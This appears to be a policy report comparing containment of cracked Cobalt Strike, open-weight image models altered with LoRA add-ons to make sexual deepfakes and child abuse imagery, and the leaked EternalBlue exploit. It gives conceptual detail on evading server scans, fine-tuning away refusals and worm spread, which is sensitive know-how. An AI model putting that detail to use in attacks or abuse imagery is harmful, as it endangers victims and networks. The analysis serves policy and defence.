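In March 2025 Fortra published results for the two years since the court order. *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 percent and that the partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time from detecting a server to taking it down was less than one week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025), the company credited much of the speed to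 automating identification, verification and notices.

Fortra's figures may well be right, but outsiders can't check them because Fortra did not publish the number it started from, how it searched or how it decided that a copy was unauthorised. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike and has an interest in showing that it has the abuse under control, and its partner Microsoft sells security software. The takedown times start at detection, so they leave out the time a server ran before anyone noticed it.

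As with reposted files, faster takedowns would lower the number of servers online even if criminals set up as many as before. An 80 percent fall in that number therefore does not mean that 80 percent fewer criminals are using cracked copies.

### What other firms counted

Two security companies that track servers across the internet found smaller declines. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 3,944 Cobalt Strike servers in 2025, down at least 34 percent from more than 6,000 in 2024. But another passage in the report puts the 2025 total above 6,000 addresses, which would mean no clear decline. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found only a slight decline in detections. By its count, Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of all control servers for such tools, down from about two-thirds in 2024, partly because the company had begun tracking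 more competing tools.

These counts can differ from Fortra's even if both are correct. They compare 2025 with 2024, whereas Fortra's two-year period began in 2023. These counts also don't separate criminals' servers from those of licensed testers. If licensed testers ran 40 percent of all servers, an 80 percent fall in the rest would reduce the total by only 48 percent.

Morpheus's 593 addresses amount to at most a tenth of the Cobalt Strike servers that Bridewell saw in 2024. In 2025, 42 percent of the servers it tracked were in China, most of them at Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Europol listed no Chinese agency among the participants in Morpheus.

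Investigations of break-ins provide the best evidence of what attackers used. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for victims, reports how often it finds Beacon. The percentages come from its *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

| Year | Share of Mandiant investigations with Beacon | Action against cracked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | |
| 2021 | 28% | |
| 2022 | 15% | Google's rules (November) |
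| 2023 | 10% | Court order (March) |
| 2024 | 5% | Operation Morpheus (June) |
| 2025 | 2% | |

This decline is far steeper than the one in the server counts, and the takedowns alone are unlikely to explain it. The share fell by almost half in 2022, before the court order, and Google's rules were in circulation for only the last six weeks of that year. From 2022 to 2025 it again fell by about half each year on average. If the court order or Morpheus sped up the decline, the effect is too small to see in six data points.

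Better detection may explain much of the early decline. Cobalt Strike had become so common that every security product looked for it, which gave attackers a reason to switch. Some had already moved to rivals such as Brute Ratel when Google published its detection rules. The takedowns may have kept pressure on attackers that would otherwise have eased, but nobody has a comparison group of similar tools that police left alone to test this.

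### Where the attackers went

Bridewell's data contain little evidence that attackers moved to Sliver, a free tool with similar functions. Sliver's share of the servers that Bridewell tracks for such tools rose from about 15 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025, but mostly because the total fell from more than 15,000 servers to 10,272. Sliver had about 2,250 servers in 2024 (15 percent of 15,000) and 2,381 in 2025, a gain of perhaps a hundred or so. Cobalt Strike lost over 2,000 in the same period, on the lower of Bridewell's two figures.

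In Recorded Future's data, RedGuard replaced Sliver as the fifth most common of these tools, as RedGuard's share rose from about 2 to 5 percent. Bridewell also highlighted AdaptixC2, which it began tracking only in 2025 and which ranked above Brute Ratel in each of the last three months of that year. Bridewell saw the ransomware group Akira using AdaptixC2. Akira's ransomware was the second most common malware in Mandiant's investigations that year.

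No single tool replaced Cobalt Strike in those investigations. The most common malware of 2025 appeared in only 3.2 percent of them, compared with 28 percent for Beacon at its peak. Attackers seem to have switched to many different tools. This helps defenders somewhat, because beginners no longer have one well-documented tool that everybody recommends, but it also gives defenders more tools to recognise. Mandiant also found that both criminals and spies keep using functions already built into their victims' systems, which need no malware and leave less for defenders to detect.

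There is less evidence that operators moved to countries where takedown notices have no effect. China and Hong Kong hosted about 56 percent of the Cobalt Strike servers that Bridewell tracked in 2024 and 58 percent in 2025. The US share also rose slightly.

These figures can't show whether attacks fell. Mandiant's percentages are shares of its own caseload, so Beacon's share could drop to 2 percent even if the number of break-ins doubled. Ransomware still featured in 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) reports 215 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, 34 percent more than a year earlier. That is a count of flaws, not attacks, and the rise may partly reflect better detection, but it doesn't suggest that attacks declined.

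Cobalt Strike was still among the ten malware families that people most often submitted to Recorded Future for analysis in that half-year. In one campaign, attackers used it alongside the same five other tools to exploit 13 vulnerabilities, some of them years old.

### Why servers gave the copies away

The takedowns depended on two features of the tool. First, its control server must accept connections from the internet so that Beacon can reach it. Defenders can therefore connect to millions of addresses and look for responses characteristic of a Cobalt Strike server. Recorded Future lists several signs, including the server's security certificate, and found that combining them worked much better than relying on one.

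To hide their servers, operators can set Cobalt Strike to disguise its traffic as ordinary web browsing. About half of the servers with such a disguise in 2025 imitated jQuery, a piece of code that millions of legitimate websites use. Operators can also put another server in front of the real one. These tricks make the search slower and less complete, but the operator still has to leave some address open for Beacon.

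Second, defenders can often tell a cracked copy from a licensed one. Paying customers receive updates, while people with cracked copies have to wait until somebody cracks the new release. An out-of-date server is therefore more likely to be illicit, but Recorded Future suggests checking its address against records of known attacks before drawing a conclusion. Without a test like this, Microsoft and the police would have risked shutting down the authorised work of Fortra's customers. The leaked source code weakens the test, because a skilled programmer could use the code to build a copy that doesn't look old.

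Neither feature applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own hardware. The prompt and the answer stay on one machine, so the model doesn't need a server that strangers can reach, and a scan of the internet won't find it. There is also no unlicensed version to look for, because a criminal and a hospital can download the same file from the same page and neither has to update it. A copy fine-tuned to stop refusing requests does differ from the original, but investigators can't test for that without access to the model.

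Some uses do expose an address. Anyone who sells access to an altered model needs a website that customers can find, and its host or a court can shut the site down, much as Microsoft shut down control servers. A fraudster who writes emails with a private model still has to send them from somewhere, and usually needs a domain where victims can send replies or passwords. Police can seize that domain without knowing whether a model wrote the emails.

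## Image models altered to make sexual abuse imagery

Open-weight image generators are the clearest evidence that widely held weights can cause large-scale harm. People use them to make sexual pictures of celebrities, classmates and children. Casper and colleagues report that altered open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Developers had published the original models, so nobody had to steal or leak them.

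### How small add-on files spread the alterations

In August 2022 the British company Stability AI, working with the US company Runway and researchers in Munich, released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Runway published version 1.5 that October. The file is a few gigabytes, and the model runs on a home computer with a good graphics card. It came with a filter for explicit pictures, but the filter was separate from the weights and users could switch it off. Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for version 2, but many users stayed with 1.5.

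The training data for a general model contains few or no pictures of any one private person, so the model can't draw a good likeness of them. Fine-tuning it on pictures of that person makes this possible. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights and produces another file of several gigabytes. Most people who make such models use a less demanding method called *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers.

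A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. Suppose one table, *W*, has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a table as large as *W*, but *B* and *A* together hold only 16,000 numbers, 1.6 percent as many as *W*. The maker shares only *B* and *A*, in an add-on file that is useless alone but works with any copy of the base model.

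*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that training an add-on for an image model can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. People who download a finished add-on don't have to train anything.

### Counting the models

Civitai is a website where people share altered image models. Hawkins and colleagues collected the details of every model that uploaders had labelled "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRA add-ons. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open image model, and almost 2,400 celebrity models appeared in December.

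Some of these celebrities were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The 100 most downloaded models made up 0.3 percent of the total but accounted for almost 10 percent of the downloads, and 97 of them depicted women.

The researchers then sorted 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, leaving out those that hardly anyone used. About 2,080 were made to depict a real person, and 96 percent of those people were women. Only 197 of these versions were on Hugging Face, whose rules forbid content published without the explicit consent of the people shown.

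Civitai had a weaker rule, which banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models of them. An uploader who chose modest sample pictures therefore broke no rule. Because uploaders had a reason to hide a sexual purpose, it is hard to say how many of the 34,439 models were made for sexual use. About 14.5 percent carried the label "sexy", and only 77 models carried the label "nude". Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they had to judge the models by their names, labels and descriptions. Some of the models may have been used for parody or fan art.

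Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people have these models or how many victims there are. One person may download 50 models, and one model can produce thousands of pictures. Models that people exchange in private groups don't appear in the figures.

A small number of accounts uploaded many of the celebrity models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded at least one, half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the busiest uploaders could slow the supply. Users had tipped the makers about $1,500 in total through the site, so few can have made the models for the tips.

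### What the Internet Watch Foundation finds

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed. It takes reports from the public, and its analysts also search for material. They assess each image under UK law, which treats an AI image like a photograph if it looks like one. The IWF adds the address of the page where the image appeared to a list that internet companies use to block pages, and adds a digital fingerprint of the image to another list that helps the companies spot copies. Cartoon-style images go on a separate list.

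In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse and identified 4,586 of them, about 1 percent, as AI-generated (*AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*). Girls appeared in 97 percent of the AI-generated images. Reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025 (*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026).

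The 1 percent figure is probably too low. Analysts used to recognise AI images by their glossy look, but in 2025 they also found grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary photographs. Some of the other 99 percent may therefore be AI-generated, and the IWF never sees images that stay on their maker's computer. The count can also jump without more people making these images, because one creator may post a large set showing the same child.

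Many of the pictures show real children. The IWF found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims of past abuse, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Offenders train these models on existing abuse images or on pictures of a child they know, and some sell the results.

### What the removals left behind

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a list published by a German non-profit in 2022 of more than 5 billion links to online pictures with captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that he had compared pictures in the set with fingerprints of known abuse images and found more than 3,200 suspected cases. Outside experts confirmed 1,008.

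LAION withdrew the set at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links, about one in every 2.5 million, with help from the IWF and others. This helped developers training new models, but other people still had copies of the old list, and the models already trained on it did not change. A model trained on a clean set could also still produce abuse imagery, because image models can combine subjects they learned separately. Thiel therefore advised developers to keep pictures of children out of any model that also learns from explicit material.

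Thiel also recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. At the end of August 2024, Runway deleted the main Stable Diffusion 1.5 page on Hugging Face, but other users with copies put the model back under another account. It was still getting more than 3 million downloads a month there when Hawkins and colleagues wrote their paper some months later. Automated downloads inflate such counts, and most users probably had harmless purposes.

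Civitai changed its rules under financial pressure. In May 2025 its card-payment company stopped serving it because of explicit AI content. The same month Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people, citing the Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act. This went much further than the earlier ban on sexual pictures, and it must have removed harmless caricatures too.

Payment companies got Civitai to ban the models within weeks, after years of criticism had failed, because a site that depends on subscriptions can't easily ignore the loss of card payments. But they had no power over people who had already downloaded the models. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. If the rest did not reappear elsewhere, the ban made most of these models harder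 for newcomers to find, though the popular ones were the most likely to survive.

### From removing files to punishing people

Lawmakers have since targeted the people who hold, sell or use the models, and the websites that run such models for customers.

| Law | Target | Is it an offence to keep a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 72 | Models and services made for child abuse images | Yes, with up to 5 years in prison | Passed in April 2026, not in force in July |
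| UK, section 99 | Tools for making fake intimate images | No | Passed in April 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and sites that don't remove them | No | In force, with the removal duty since May 2026 |
| EU nudification ban | Systems that make intimate images without consent or child abuse images | No | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

#### Britain

It was already a crime in Britain to create, possess or share AI images of child abuse, but not to have a model built for making them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "thing" made or adapted for creating such images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both add-on files and subscription websites. British people and companies can also commit the offence abroad.

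People have a defence if they received the file unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. A hosting company commits no offence if it did not know about the file and removes it promptly once it finds out. The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets offenders who optimise models to make abuse imagery. Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself therefore stays legal. Courts may face harder cases, such as a model that one person adapted to make adult pornography and others used to make abuse images.

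Section 99 covers nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Mondaq lists making, adapting and supplying them as offences, but not possession. Neither section took effect automatically when the Act became law. Datalaw noted that some other provisions had started on 29 June, while many of the new offences still awaited regulations. The official text still marked section 72 as not in force in late July 2026, so a police officer who found a model covered by that section on a suspect's laptop could not yet have used the new offence.

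#### The United States

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, websites that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can take action against sites that don't.

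The Act covers pictures after someone has published them, but not the models. Britain's 2026 Act includes a similar 48-hour duty and makes those who fail to comply personally criminally liable, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. EU law sets no fixed deadline, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored*.

#### The European Union

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act. Nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or one that generates child abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit".

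A provider breaks the rule if it offers a system intended for such images, or if it offers a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards such as filters or refusal training. The safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". Fine-tuning probably counts as a significant modification. If so, the developer of an open-weight model would not have to prevent it. Under the regulation, what a developer must fix later also depends on how it distributes the model. This leaves responsibility for altered models mostly with whoever alters or offers them.

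Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the bans, and individuals can complain or go to court. On the first day the bans applied, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It had published only draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

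### The first day of the EU ban

Nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. The other site fell under Estonian law and appeared to have been taken down, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). Austria's Green party complained in a press release that the country had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

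Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a lifelike picture of a woman or man who did not exist, to avoid violating anyone. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The sites mainly relied on a checkbox or a warning asking users to confirm that they had consent. The results are strong evidence of weak safeguards, but they don't prove that the sites broke the ban, which protects only identifiable people. The testers want regulators either to see how the sites process pictures or to let researchers test them legally with photographs that real people have donated.

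At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Shutting down such a site leaves the weights in circulation, but the next operator has to find a host, arrange a way to take payments and win back visitors. The sites in the test depended on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and one advertised on Meta.

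Search engines can keep showing results from websites that have closed. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, they found search results from domains that had since closed, for example because authorities had seized them. They want search engines to delete every result from a seized domain automatically. They also want EU rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's portrait.

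### Objections and replies

Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that the US deadline will lead sites to delete lawful pictures. The Take It Down Act protects a site that removes a lawful picture in good faith, while a site that hesitates over a genuine complaint risks a penalty, so deleting is safer. The act also has no counter-notice like the one in copyright law. Supporters reply that a fake nude can spread through a school in an afternoon, and that a site can restore a picture it deleted by mistake. Restoring a picture is a better remedy for a holiday photograph than for a news picture that loses its value within two days. A counter-notice would do victims little harm if the picture stayed offline during the review.

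The EU's lawmakers defended their ban by pointing out that it leaves out cartoons, pictures of people who don't exist, and nudes made with consent, and that it allows for medical uses. Because of these limits, enforcers have to establish that a picture shows a real person who didn't consent to it.

Banning the base models would affect many more legitimate users. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues sorted by hand, about 90 percent of the Stable Diffusion versions had names and descriptions that suggested neither sexual content nor a real person. Britain and the EU largely avoid this problem by basing their rules on what someone made a model for or what safeguards it has.

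A developer that runs a safety test to see whether its model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if the model does. The EU regulation accepts this testing where national law permits it, and the British Act lets a minister authorise organisations to hold and test such models.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can see what a person does with a model at home. The AI Act has always exempted people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users. Making fake nudes in private is therefore mainly a matter for national criminal law, and the IWF notes that AI-generated abuse images are not illegal in every EU country.

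A possession offence lets police bring a charge if they find a model while searching a device for another reason, and it may deter people who would otherwise download one out of curiosity. It does little to help police find the device. British border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds, but the scan recognises only images already in a police database, so it misses newly generated ones.

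### Whether harm has fallen

Nobody has shown that any of these measures reduced the number of victims. The best evidence of an effect on a single site comes from Civitai's controls on models depicting children. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and it was removing another 5 to 10 such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making photorealistic pictures of minors, although the site had thousands of models of adult women. A host that checks uploads can evidently keep its own site largely free of the models it bans. Nobody knows whether the blocked models were uploaded elsewhere.

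The IWF's totals are harder to interpret. It found 8,029 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Video accounts for the whole increase. The British government's factsheet gives 3,443 videos, a rise of 26,385 percent, which implies only 13 the year before. Still images must then have fallen by roughly a third, from about 7,000 to 4,586.

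The removals of 2024 and 2025 may not have caused that drop. Offenders may have switched to video as the models improved, and analysts may have missed more of the images that look like ordinary photographs. The main British and EU measures can't explain the drop, because they came later.

Reports from victims suggest the opposite. Children in the UK can ask the IWF and the helpline Childline to get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 they made 420 such reports about images they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may not involve AI, and reports may have risen because more children learned that the service exists.

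## The leaked NSA exploit EternalBlue

The owner of a Windows computer could block the exploit EternalBlue by installing a free update, whereas people can do little to stop someone from making a fake nude of them. Microsoft released the update a month before the exploit leaked, but so many computers lacked it that attackers could still use EternalBlue in two outbreaks that cost their victims billions of dollars.

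The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and breaking into foreign computers. It has not publicly acknowledged writing EternalBlue, but hardly anyone disputes that it did. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016, offered to auction hacking tools taken from the agency, and published several batches over the following months.

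| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry worm spreads | 28 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya worm spreads | 46 |

Owners therefore had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya.

Microsoft usually thanks whoever reports a flaw, but it credited nobody for this one. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) notes that the Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January, so the NSA probably knew that a leak was possible. According to later press reports, the agency had used the flaw for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft.

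The leak looked harmless because Microsoft had already fixed most of the Windows flaws involved, and Fortune (2017) called it a dud.

### How a worm could use it

Windows computers share files and printers through a system called Server Message Block (SMB). A computer with file sharing switched on waits for messages from other machines. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice that accompanied the patch, warned that an attacker could run code on a computer by sending a specially crafted message to the oldest version of SMB. The attacker needed no password, and the computer's user didn't have to click on anything.

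This made the flaw ideal for a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. WannaCry scanned for other computers with file sharing on and used EternalBlue to install itself on those without the patch. It encrypted the victim's files and demanded at least $300 in bitcoin. One person can attack every vulnerable computer a worm reaches, so the number of capable attackers matters much less than it does for a tool that someone has to operate by hand.

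Patching a computer also helps protect unpatched ones from a worm. Suppose each infected computer sends the worm to five others before someone cleans it up. If none of them has the patch, one infection leads to 5 new ones, then 25, and almost 10 million in the tenth round. If 60 percent have the patch, each computer infects only two others, and the tenth round adds about 1,000 infections. Above 80 percent, each infects fewer than one on average and the outbreak dies out. In practice, patched computers are not evenly distributed, so a worm can still spread quickly through a hospital where nobody has installed the patch.

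### The domain that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry began to spread at about 8 a.m. UTC on 12 May. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, ran a copy on a test machine, saw it trying to contact an unregistered web domain, and registered the domain. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), published under his pseudonym MalwareTech, he explains that this was routine and that he had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year to count infections and look for ways to stop them.

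Hutchins did not yet know that WannaCry shut itself down whenever it reached the domain. He thinks its creators meant this as a defence against researchers. Some test systems answer every request, even one for a domain that doesn't exist, so an answer would have been a sign that somebody was studying the program. Once the domain existed, new copies of the worm everywhere got an answer and stopped before encrypting any files.

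Hutchins warned that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again. Versions with different domains appeared about a day later, and researchers registered those too. Other attackers flooded the original domain with traffic. If they had forced it offline, WannaCry would have started encrypting files again. Some internet providers and companies may have blocked the domain because they thought it was part of the attack, which would have put their own computers at risk.

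The usual estimate of 200,000 affected computers is probably too low. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) counted about 727,000 internet addresses, probably belonging to victims, that contacted the domain in roughly two weeks. The number of computers could be higher or lower, because an office can share one address and a computer can use several over time. The company estimated that the worm had locked a few hundred thousand computers before Hutchins registered the domain, and reached another 2 to 3 million afterwards without locking them.

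By December, Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million blocked attacks. This count is a poor measure of how many computers were at risk, because an infected machine contacts the domain every time it restarts, and the worm can infect the same machine repeatedly. Kryptos Logic also sells security services and had reason to stress the scale of an attack that its employee had stopped.

### What happened in British hospitals

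WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, although the NHS was not its target. It locked computers at 34 of them. The other 46 had mostly shut down their own systems as a precaution or relied on those of an infected trust, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

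Hospitals lost access to patient records, scanners and laboratory equipment. Five had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500 by adding the usual number of follow-up visits. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled.

All the infected organisations were running Windows without the patch. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have updated them. The NHS's technology agency had sent trusts alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but nobody checked whether the trusts had acted on them. The agency had inspected the computer security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

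The National Audit Office adds that better management of internet firewalls would have protected even the unpatched organisations. It found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, although inspectors had not looked closely at how leaders handled computer security. Larger trusts were more likely to be infected, possibly because they had merged several computer systems and ran many versions of Windows.

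Estimates of the cost differ widely. The UK government's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* puts it at £92 million. About £19 million of that is lost care, assuming the attack disrupted 1 percent of NHS activity for a week. Nearly all the rest is the cost of restoring computers. The government had only a few anecdotal reports of that cost, so it assumed an average for each organisation, based on its size and how badly the attack disrupted it.

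*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records instead, comparing activity at infected and uninfected trusts before, during and after the attack. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients during the week of the attack, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million (95 percent confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). This figure covers only hospital care at infected trusts and leaves out computer repairs, so it doesn't contradict the government's total of £92 million, but it suggests that most of that total depends on a cost nobody measured.

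Researchers found no increase in deaths in emergency departments. They pointed out that deaths are a crude measure, and that they could not tell from their data whether a delayed scan or cancer appointment made anyone sicker.

### Old computers and the emergency patch

Microsoft had stopped providing free security updates for Windows XP in 2014. It still made them for organisations that paid for special support, so a patch already existed when WannaCry struck. On the day of the attack, Microsoft gave the patch to everyone who used Windows XP, Windows 8 or Windows Server 2003, a step that its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called "highly unusual".

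The emergency patch probably prevented few WannaCry infections, because Hutchins had already registered the domain and few of the infected machines ran Windows XP. The XP finding comes from Graham Cluley's *Windows XP ‘did not contribute much’ to WannaCry infection totals*. About 5 percent of NHS equipment still ran XP, including some scanners that hospitals couldn't update themselves. The patch helped protect such machines from the next worm if their suppliers installed it.

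Free emergency patches may encourage owners to put off replacing old systems if they expect another patch each time, and Microsoft has to pay engineers to maintain software it sold 15 years earlier. The case for releasing a finished patch is much stronger during an outbreak, because every vulnerable computer can spread the worm to others.

### NotPetya

Attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, and hidden malware in its updates. On 27 June they used this access to release NotPetya. It spread to other computers by using EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, and by logging in with passwords it had stolen from infected ones.

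NotPetya used stolen passwords to spread to computers that had Microsoft's patch. A company could patch 999 of its 1,000 machines and still lose most of them if the worm entered through the unpatched one and found an administrator's password there. NotPetya also had no kill-switch domain that someone could register to stop it.

NotPetya spread from Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies. The American drug maker Merck reported losses of about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The White House put worldwide damage at about $10 billion but did not publish its method, and these three companies' losses add up to only about 16 percent of that. One risk-modelling company estimated losses from WannaCry at up to $4 billion, much of it from interrupted business. The WannaCry attackers collected roughly $140,000 in ransom.

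Nobody has worked out how much of NotPetya's damage came from EternalBlue and how much from stolen passwords. The evidence for blaming unpatched machines is therefore much stronger for WannaCry than for NotPetya.

### How many computers stayed exposed

After WannaCry, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found at least 91,081 devices still vulnerable to EternalBlue (Shodan, *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*). *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) reports that Shodan found 5,565 in July 2022, about 94 percent fewer. Some owners had patched their machines, but others had probably replaced them or taken them off the internet.

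Higher figures often include computers that were not vulnerable to EternalBlue. The security company Rapid7 (2019) estimated that between 500,000 and 1 million Windows file-sharing (SMB) services were open to the internet, but many of these had the patch. The lower figure came from researchers who left out networks that had asked not to be scanned. Many internet providers had also begun to block SMB traffic after EternalBlue, which protected some customers who had done nothing themselves.

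None of these scans reach computers behind a company's firewall, where a worm does most of its damage once it gets in. The exploit also stayed in use. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) reported about 1.5 million EternalBlue connections from one cloud provider, DigitalOcean, to the decoy computers Rapid7 runs to attract attacks. Most attacks on the decoys came from computers that were themselves infected, so attacks could continue years after the person who released a worm had lost interest.

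### How investigators identified the attackers

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Who the US and UK blamed | North Korea | Russia's military |
| When they did so | December 2017, after 7 months | February 2018, after almost 8 months |
| First US charges made public | September 2018, against one programmer | October 2020, against six military intelligence officers |
| Main sanctions | US in 2018 and 2019, EU in 2020 | US in 2018, EU in 2020 |
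| Convictions | None | None |

#### North Korea and WannaCry

The first public clue came within days, when Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, noticed that an early version of WannaCry from February 2017 shared a piece of code with malware used by the Lazarus group. Investigators had already linked Lazarus to North Korea, the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

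Programmers routinely copy code from one another, so a match often means little. Kryptos Logic found this match more telling because the code had an unusual purpose. It disguised the malware's traffic as an ordinary encrypted connection, and the disguise contained distinctive mistakes that researchers had already seen in Lazarus malware. But a capable outsider could have copied the code from a published sample, so on this evidence alone, Kryptos Logic thought it possible that someone else had written the worm.

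The FBI had evidence that private researchers lacked. In a complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, it described about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. Agents found that the same accounts, computers and North Korean internet addresses appeared repeatedly in the preparations for the attacks on Sony and the bank. They connected WannaCry to those attacks through shared code and servers. Park had worked in China for Chosun Expo, a company the FBI described as a front for the North Korean government.

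The United States made the complaint public nine months after first blaming North Korea. Until then, people outside government had to rely mostly on the malware and official statements. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan supported the accusation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate investigations would be, because allies share intelligence and may have relied on the same sources. North Korea denied involvement.

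#### Russia and NotPetya

Within a week, Ukraine accused Russia's security services of the NotPetya attack. Some evidence supported the accusation. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore victims' files, so money was an unlikely motive. They launched it through a program used mainly in Ukraine, the day before a Ukrainian public holiday. The security company ESET also linked the attack to a group that had repeatedly attacked Ukrainian organisations.

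These facts suggest that an enemy of Ukraine was responsible, but they don't identify a particular Russian agency. In November 2017 the CIA reportedly concluded with high confidence that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, was behind the attack. Three months later Britain said that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, and the United States and other allies made similar statements. They published little of the intelligence supporting these claims.

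The US indictment of October 2020 named six officers of GRU Unit 74455 and described what prosecutors alleged each had done, including who had written parts of NotPetya. None of the six has stood trial, so the allegations have not been tested in court. Russia denied the charges.

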